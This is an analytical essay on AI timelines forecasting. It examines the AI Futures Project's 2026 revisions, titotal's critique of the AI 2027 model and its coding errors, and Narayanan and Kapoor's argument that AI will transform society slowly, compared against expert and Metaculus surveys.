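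The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. So far, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points the index has risen. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. In August the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, in line with Anthropic's record. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

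Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on much more than how good the AI is. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by charging more for the same amount of computing. It's also unclear what level of revenue would show that a company had automated its coding.

The forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, because an automated coder corresponds to a fairly definite uplift and because they expect uplift to follow a more regular curve than time horizons do. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift than time horizons "if only we had the data". By August the data were better but still consisted largely of surveys and private estimates, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them.

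### The uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also published a simple version of the uplift method that works without the full model. It needs only today's uplift, its rate of growth, and the uplift at which coding counts as automated.

Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2x. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4x. Kokotajlo also drew on the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7x speed-up for all AI research labour, including work other than coding.

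The method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. If the gain doubles every five months, an uplift of 2x becomes 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty.

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is a cautious reading of Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Part of this jump came from one unusually strong system, Mythos Preview, and allowing for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a longer one partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. If employees overstate the gain by the same factor in every survey, the doubling time doesn't change. However, the two surveys weren't quite alike, because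 the earlier figure was a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean.

Kokotajlo set the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Going from 2x to 20x means the gain over 1x grows from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The table varies one input at a time.

| Months from August 2026 (arithmetic) | Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months | Arrival |
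|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Faster growth | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| Anthropic's survey | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Top of METR's range | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Bottom of METR's range | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Higher target | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

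The target makes little difference here. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds only about four months. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where Lifland and Jurkovic had disagreed about the target by a factor of 80. Present uplift matters much more. METR's lowest figure and Anthropic's survey, which both try to measure it, lead to dates more than two and a half years apart.

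Kokotajlo's median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than this calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the growth of effective compute. He accepted the model's result but moved it one month earlier, only because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence for that date because the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had already seen what the simple uplift model predicted. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute an automated coder needs. They share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about chips, staff and AI's help with research, so a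 mistake there would shift all three dates together.

Lifland and Halstead again gave later dates than the model. Lifland still worried, as in December, about unknown mistakes and scarce data, but he adjusted less than he had for the AI 2027 model because the group had tested the new one more thoroughly. Halstead thought the new model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and gave 60% instead. He suggested that AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold it back. As evidence for earlier dates, he cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

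The three also differed greatly in how certain they were. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ended in April 2030, Halstead's in January 2050 and Lifland's in October 2070. All three gave at least a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by mid-2027.

### The return to 2027

The largest revision came in November, less than three months later, in response to METR's report on Anthropic. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, which faster workers don't supply. *AI 2027* reaches that speedup about five months later.

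Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. The forecasters tried to work out what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Approach | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
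| Extending the labour uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only model runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

For the last row, the forecasters kept the August model and discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs were unlikely under the model, and in them AI usually has better research taste than in the simple extrapolation. The dates are later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. Most of the other approaches are conservative in leaving out any further acceleration from AI's help, but employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

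All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow AI development, because companies were not on track to make such a researcher share human goals.

METR's rough estimate was the biggest reason for the change. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If it were 1.3x and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, AI's own effect would work out to about 1.24x, close to the level the forecasters used for May.

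Some readers who took the METR findings seriously still thought the forecasters had gone too far. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, grew less comfortable with that position over the following weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later often think the hard part comes afterwards, when AI needs data from fields where it is hard to collect, and an acceleration inside Anthropic is not evidence about that step. The objection applies to the 35–65% forecast but not to the date for the superhuman researcher.

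Kokotajlo had warned in December 2025 that public evidence might run out just as it became most important. Longer tasks cost METR far more to build and to test on people, and he feared that it would have largely stopped measuring time horizons by 2027. Outsiders might then be unable to tell whether AI was improving steadily or starting to accelerate without limit. The November forecast depends on evidence that is already largely private. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report because it considered them commercially sensitive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

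## The objection that the dates come from the modelling choices

Outsiders can check the original *AI 2027* timelines model, unlike much of the evidence behind the November forecast, because its code is public. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal reviewed the code, about 300 lines, and concluded that the early dates came from choices with little evidence behind them. The critique did not cover the story or the other supplements. Lifland checked it for factual errors, and AI Futures Project later paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The group's full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in late 2025.

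### A curve that reaches infinity

Titotal's main target was the superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling shrinks α. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on, which is a geometric series, and the first n of them add up to

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed T₀ ÷ α. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the time before the end of 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite. Solving for the horizon H at time t, with H₀ as the starting horizon, gives

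H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

Titotal put 2030 into this formula and got a complex number, because by then the expression in brackets is negative.

The limit T₀ ÷ α doesn't contain H₀, so the starting horizon has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes, which would add more than 13 years to the forecast if every doubling took 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the extra doublings delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months (own calculation).

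The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In its view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker AI would start earlier on the same curve, where doublings are slower. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years in total (own calculation). This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, though the published code didn't make the adjustment. The forecast from 15 minutes still depends just as much on T₀ and α.

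The simulation drew most of its inputs from ranges, but it fixed α at 10% in every superexponential run. The table shows the results for other values of α, assuming a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a first doubling time of 4.5 months and no speedup from AI.

| Each doubling is shorter by (own calculation) | Ten-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | spring 2031 | never |
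| 5% | mid-2029 | autumn 2032 |
| 10% | spring 2028 | end of 2028 |
| 15% | mid-2027 | autumn 2027 |
| 20% | early 2027 | early 2027 |

Lifland added a range for α in his May 2025 revision. According to the updated supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic, this moved the median of each model by only one month. A range centred near 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, so the median hardly moves. The dates can still shift by years if the centre is wrong, so the small change offers only limited reassurance.

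### Why the authors kept the curve

Titotal accepted that a curve that ends in infinity could still describe the next few years well, but wanted a reason to prefer this one. The April forecast gave several, one of which was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. The rumoured delay was seven months for GPT-4 and about one month for Grok 3. The group took the shrinking delay as a sign of acceleration, an argument it has since dropped. Titotal thought the delay implied a slower trend, because if the older models were ready long before their release, progress since then has taken more time than the release dates suggest.

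The forecast also claimed that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the 10% figure fits the claim. Titotal doubted the claim because an amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes experience, and because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

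The group replied that it should have given superexponential growth more weight, although its new model gave later dates overall. It relied mainly on Lifland's earlier argument that an AI better than people at every task would have no limit on its horizon. METR defines a task's length by how long a person takes, so an AI would have an infinite horizon if it could succeed at human tasks of any length, even if it couldn't solve infinitely hard problems.

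Lifland tested the idea on imaginary human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. Suppose a programmer has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt, gets 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which passes 80% when p is about 1.6%. With a million attempts, p only has to be about 1.6 in a million. The demanding assumption is that the programmer can recognise success, which is easy for a program with good tests but not for a vague year-long project.

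A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI would be a finite system with a finite horizon. The group agreed that exponential trends are much more common in general, but defended modelling METR's trend as superexponential.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. The group accepted that growth might stay close to exponential until shortly before superintelligence, though it thought this less likely. Lifland's intuition, based on his experience of coding, was that the bend becomes substantial between horizons of weeks and months. If each doubling took 4.5 months until the horizon reached one working month, and only then did each doubling start to take 10% less time than the one before, reaching a ten-year horizon would take about 65 months instead of 37 (own calculation).

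Lifland also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that fit his estimates better and was as simple, so he kept the old formula for the next model, with a median α of 8%.

His view has some newer support. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research judges that growth in 50% time horizons is already well into a superexponential phase. The essay is mostly about software tasks on which an AI can test its work and keep trying. It also reports that poor judgement still holds AI back on many other kinds of task.

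### Running the model backwards

In the model, the factor by which AI speeds up research starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with Lifland's inputs. This makes even the curve that the forecasters called exponential grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. They have since added a note that "exponential" describes the curve before AI's help is included.

Titotal tested this part of the model by running it back to 2022. The factor for that year came out at about 0.6, which would mean that researchers were worse off with AI than without it. The result also implied that AI progress had sped up by about two-thirds since then, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. Titotal calculated that for the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, it would have to give only 1.17 for a superhuman coder, a 17% speed-up.

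The group traced the problem to a coding error rather than the badly chosen formula Titotal had blamed. Lifland had meant only the part of the factor above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole factor, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended calculation gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, while the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median about nine months later. The corrected factor can't fall below 1, and it roughly agrees with six people's estimates of how much past AI systems helped.

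Titotal had also complained that the model's curves fitted METR's past measurements poorly. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits them better and the exponential one worse. A rough check against GPT-3 gives the same ranking, though neither curve comes very close. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds, nearly nine doublings below 15 minutes. Counted back from March 2025, the superexponential curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019 and the exponential one in late 2021 (own calculation, leaving out AI's help). The group attributed the improved fit largely to luck, because nobody had tested the fit before publication.

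The group also argued against relying too heavily on such tests, because METR measured the earliest models on a separate set of very short tasks and the full trend combines three task sets with different properties. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, appreciated the substance of the critique but thought titotal went too far in several places in demanding that calculations match past data. Still, this test led to the discovery of the largest error in the code, and the forecasters could have run it themselves.

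Together with the changes Peter Johnson prompted in May, the corrections moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group considers revisions of this size normal in a young field and points out that 30% is still a serious possibility.

### The curve fit that the code ignored

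The forecasters' preferred method began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and their write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores. Titotal found that the code did not include this fit. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates for when the benchmark would be saturated. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran to January 2031 and Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025.

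The fit also depended on a guess about where the scores would level off, which is very hard to estimate for an S-shaped curve before growth has started to slow. When titotal fitted a curve without fixing its maximum, the scores seemed to have nearly peaked already. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a maximum of about 2.0 and reported that changing it by 0.25 either way made little difference. With a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never reach the 1.5 that they counted as saturation.

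The group had the better argument about the maximum. METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0, so a curve that levels off near 0.5 can't be right. The group also defended adjusting a fitted result by judgement, and noted that the write-up had listed each forecaster's dates and explained why they expected the fit to be slightly off. But it added a sentence clarifying that the dates were only partly based on the curve.

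The group largely conceded titotal's wider complaint that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose. The forecasters had to guess when the benchmark would saturate and then guess the time horizon and doubling time at that date, although they could have started from METR's current measurements. The stage was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons, and the group removed it from the next model.

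### The publicised graph

The *AI 2027* website showed METR's measurements with a line rising steeply through them to a superhuman coder in 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph that included new AI systems, as early and weak evidence for the forecast. Titotal pointed out that neither timelines model had produced the line. Its caption described doublings that each got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse.

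Lifland confirmed that the line was only a rough illustration, and the group apologised. The group had wanted the line to roughly follow the path in the story, and Lifland ran out of time to replace it with a real run of the model. While preparing its longer reply, the group found that the line also didn't match its caption. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon.

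In its defence, the group compared the line with actual runs of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The line was at the edge of the range of those runs, with higher horizons during 2025 than a typical run, so new AI systems would have appeared to support the forecast even more if plotted against a typical run. This is a fair reply to the charge that the graph flattered the forecast, but people were still judging the model by how well the data fitted a line that the model hadn't produced. The group also acknowledged that the new results mostly showed fast doubling and gave little evidence about whether doublings were getting shorter.

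### Two curves through the same data

Titotal's most general objection, which would apply even to a model with no mistakes, is that curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Titotal fitted the superexponential formula to METR's eleven data points and got a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter. Another formula, which titotal called "quadexp", also has three adjustable numbers and speeds up over time, but never becomes infinite. It fits the data about as well, but gives a time horizon of only a few months in 2030, by which time the superexponential curve has become infinite.

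A forecaster who has a reason to trust some data points more than others can defend many more curves. Titotal drew six as examples, without endorsing any or calling them equally likely.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
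| The 2024–25 rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Some of these have since become hard to defend. The two fastest curves put automated coding in mid-2026, but in August 2026 the forecasters still placed it in the future. METR's steeper trend in 2026 counts against a return to seven-month doublings. The curves in the third and fourth rows remain defensible, and their dates for the same milestone are two years apart.

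The group liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited its own blog. Lifland found quadexp less plausible than his own curve, but he was relying on intuition, and he agreed that his choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. Titotal would rather not add complications that can't be tested with so few data points. Lifland replied that if a model leaves out something like AI's help with research, forecasters just end up adjusting for it by intuition afterwards, where nobody can see the adjustment.

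### Whether a rough model is better than none

Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to people basing life decisions on them, which titotal had seen happen after *AI 2027*. Titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. A law degree, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it is worth less if AGI comes soon. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, and someone who avoids long commitments because of the uncertainty is assuming it could be near. Even planning for extreme uncertainty requires some idea of the odds, because a person who thinks AGI equally likely in each of the next thousand years should plan very differently from one who gives some weight to the dates AI researchers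 name.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, takes a similar view while accepting the technical criticisms. Its writer had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when experimenting with the code.

Others in the discussion thought a formal model can be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in national output. Another example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper used to argue for austerity across Europe until critics found a spreadsheet error. In both cases the numbers gave a weak argument more authority than it deserved.

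Lifland partly accepted that this could happen with his own work. The supplement hadn't said prominently that many of its inputs were guesses. He hesitated to add a warning because he feared that people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting would then dismiss the work entirely, but one went up in December 2025. His argument for explicit models supports publishing them more than it supports believing their dates. Titotal could find a nine-month error because the code was public, which would have been impossible with an unexplained hunch.

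### A check on a view held for other reasons

Some defenders thought titotal had criticised the wrong thing, because the model was only a sanity check on a story the authors found plausible anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland said this account was somewhat accurate but understated the model's role. Kokotajlo's original 2027 date had come partly from a very crude forerunner of the benchmark method, and the later modelling helped move his median to 2028. He and Lifland said they would have rewritten the story if the model had led them to think 2027 was implausible.

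If the model served as a check, it is much weaker evidence, because a check is informative only if it could have failed. Both forecasters gave at least a 40% chance to a curve that, with their median inputs, becomes infinite before 2029 whatever the starting horizon, so the model was very unlikely to rule out 2027. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs to suit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the story. The team sent the model to the people who saw the later drafts, but he thought almost none of them had looked at it.

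### What still applies to the 2026 model

Titotal's objection to α applies almost unchanged to the AI Futures Model, where the same parameter appears as the doubling difficulty growth factor, equal to 1 − α. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calls the model extremely sensitive to this factor. Changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One reader set it to 1 in the December 2025 version, so that doublings stopped getting shorter, and got 2042.

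The new model is also more complicated, with 33 parameters compared with eight in METR's alternative. The METR researcher who built the alternative admired the attempt to model takeoff in detail and thought some of the detail was necessary. But a model with more parameters can depend more on its assumptions and fit past data for the wrong reasons, and it is harder for outsiders to understand.

The methods the group added in August 2026 answer part of the objection. The simple uplift calculation doesn't use a curve that reaches infinity to produce its dates, though they depend heavily on the disputed estimate of present uplift. Titotal's argument about the infinite horizon also doesn't apply to most of the November estimates, but the argument about fitting curves to a few data points still does, because the evidence of acceleration covers only a short period.

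Titotal also thought that the original model understated its uncertainty, and the group agreed to some extent. The newer model probably did too, since it had given a very low probability to the speed-up that prompted the November revision. If METR's estimate is right, this time the model had predicted progress that was too slow.

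## The view that AI will change society slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even someone who knew when coding would be automated would know little about when AI will transform society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the transformation will take decades however fast AI's abilities improve. They still consider AI important, and in their newsletter of the same name they say their expectations for its effect on jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists in the field expect.

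The central claim of this view is that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and that a lot has to happen before a better model is widely used.

### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through society, which they call diffusion. They later split diffusion into two parts. Individuals learn to use a product, and organisations and laws change to fit it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides, from a World Bank conference, use programming as an example. The large language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters.

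Products take time because they have to be reliable, and developers often discover failures only in real use. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing a million times. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes the difference in speed to the field trials that each stage of developing a self-driving car requires. An AI that books travel is less dangerous, but its mistakes still cost customers money. Much of a company's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm.

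Adoption depends on how fast people and institutions change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

In medicine and other risky fields, safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

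Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on invention. AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas, and new scientific knowledge often requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies won't allow AI companies to expand at will. But they say their argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast. When many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle whether they are right about society, and evidence about how people use AI is more relevant.

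### How widely people use AI

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI still seems to have spread much faster than personal computers, which only 20% of adults had adopted within three years of the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each.

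They draw the same distinction between access and use elsewhere. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

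These figures all predate 2026. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which is hard to explain if customers barely use its products. Revenue can grow this fast while economic growth stays average, because even a small share of a very large economy is a lot of money.

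Neither fact is strong evidence against a short timeline. *AI 2027* also predicts gradual adoption until AI takes over most AI research, so both sides expect the economy to look ordinary in the years before that.

### Why there may be no AGI moment

One common definition of AGI is a system that can do every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the set of such tasks keeps changing, because when a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Even if AI could someday do all of today's jobs, people might by then have different ones, many of them supervising AI or specifying what it should do.

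In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their position in the subtitle: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits. For decades, researchers expected that any machine able to pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, would be humanlike in other important ways. Language models can now arguably pass the test without being humanlike in most of those ways.

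The argument that people will move to new work assumes that they can learn the new tasks before AI does. An AI that learned any new job as well as the best humans, and worked more cheaply, would take the new jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they don't think anyone can build such an AI in a laboratory. They think it would need long experience of the real world, which would again slow progress.

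### Automating research inside one company

The forecasters reply that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Lifland and colleagues define the automated coder by what the leading AI company would do with its own engineers, so no hospital, factory or regulator has to adopt anything before that milestone. The company builds the tool and decides when to trust it. If faster research then produces an AI better than people at nearly everything, that AI could help overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

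Scott Alexander's response to the essay centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They answered that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In September 2025, they also thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved recursive self-improvement.

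In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which makes "nowhere close" harder to defend. The estimate doesn't show to what extent faster AI research would carry over into medicine, manufacturing or government. Experts were already divided on that. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports that some expected automated AI research to transform the economy and others were sceptical. METR's pilot survey had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, too few to settle the question.

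### Later dates from larger groups

Larger surveys also give later dates than the AI Futures Project. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. Experts also disagreed widely: differences between them accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

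In a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

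These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than 2050 (own calculation).

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In what appears to be the site's latest listing from 2026, about 1,800 people gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI, a less demanding milestone. The median for the first general AI was 8 November 2030. In March it had been September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, so it may have moved nearly two years earlier within months.

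| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most panellists agree that AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, handles robotics and does well on knowledge and programming tests | November 2030 |
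| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap. A company could have an AI capable enough to meet the panel's definition long before it sold one cheaply enough, and most panellists might take longer still to agree that it qualified. The Metaculus question includes robotics, which the panel leaves out, but otherwise relies mostly on tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, specifies that participants in the conversation test can also exchange images and audio, which makes the test stricter than it may sound. But Longterm Wiki notes that a system could pass every test and still be unable to work independently enough to replace employees.

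Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to another Metaculus question, which measures "human-machine intelligence parity" with exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They weren't surprised that its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, because exam results don't show whether AI can replace professionals.

But definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are decades earlier than the expert panel's, because the project uses a higher standard of ability. The experts also expected slower progress on METR's time horizons, where everyone uses the same measure. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, which is roughly five and a half months at four months per doubling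 and under ten months at the old rate of seven (own calculation). METR published this result near the end of the survey, so many panellists may not have seen it.

The panel doesn't clearly side with Narayanan and Kapoor either. When asked how important AI would be by 2040, experts gave on average a 35% chance that it would be the technology of a century, as electricity was. They gave another 35% chance that it would be more important than that, including an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans.

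### Planning without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters of such a catastrophe have neither a record of similar events, like the accident data car insurers use, nor an exact model, like the one poker players use to calculate odds.

They are especially wary of *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on models that anyone can download. These limits may help if the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, because governments would have only a few companies to watch. But if people misusing ordinary AI is the main danger, the same limits concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect every product that relies on it.

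Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from damage whatever its source. Governments could help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully, and protect whistleblowers. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. They were freely available to attackers, but defenders used them to repair their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that teenagers could still bring down major websites for a period in the internet's early years.

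Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point themselves in 2026, and their case depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. They accept that temporary limits on access can give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so such limits can't do much more.

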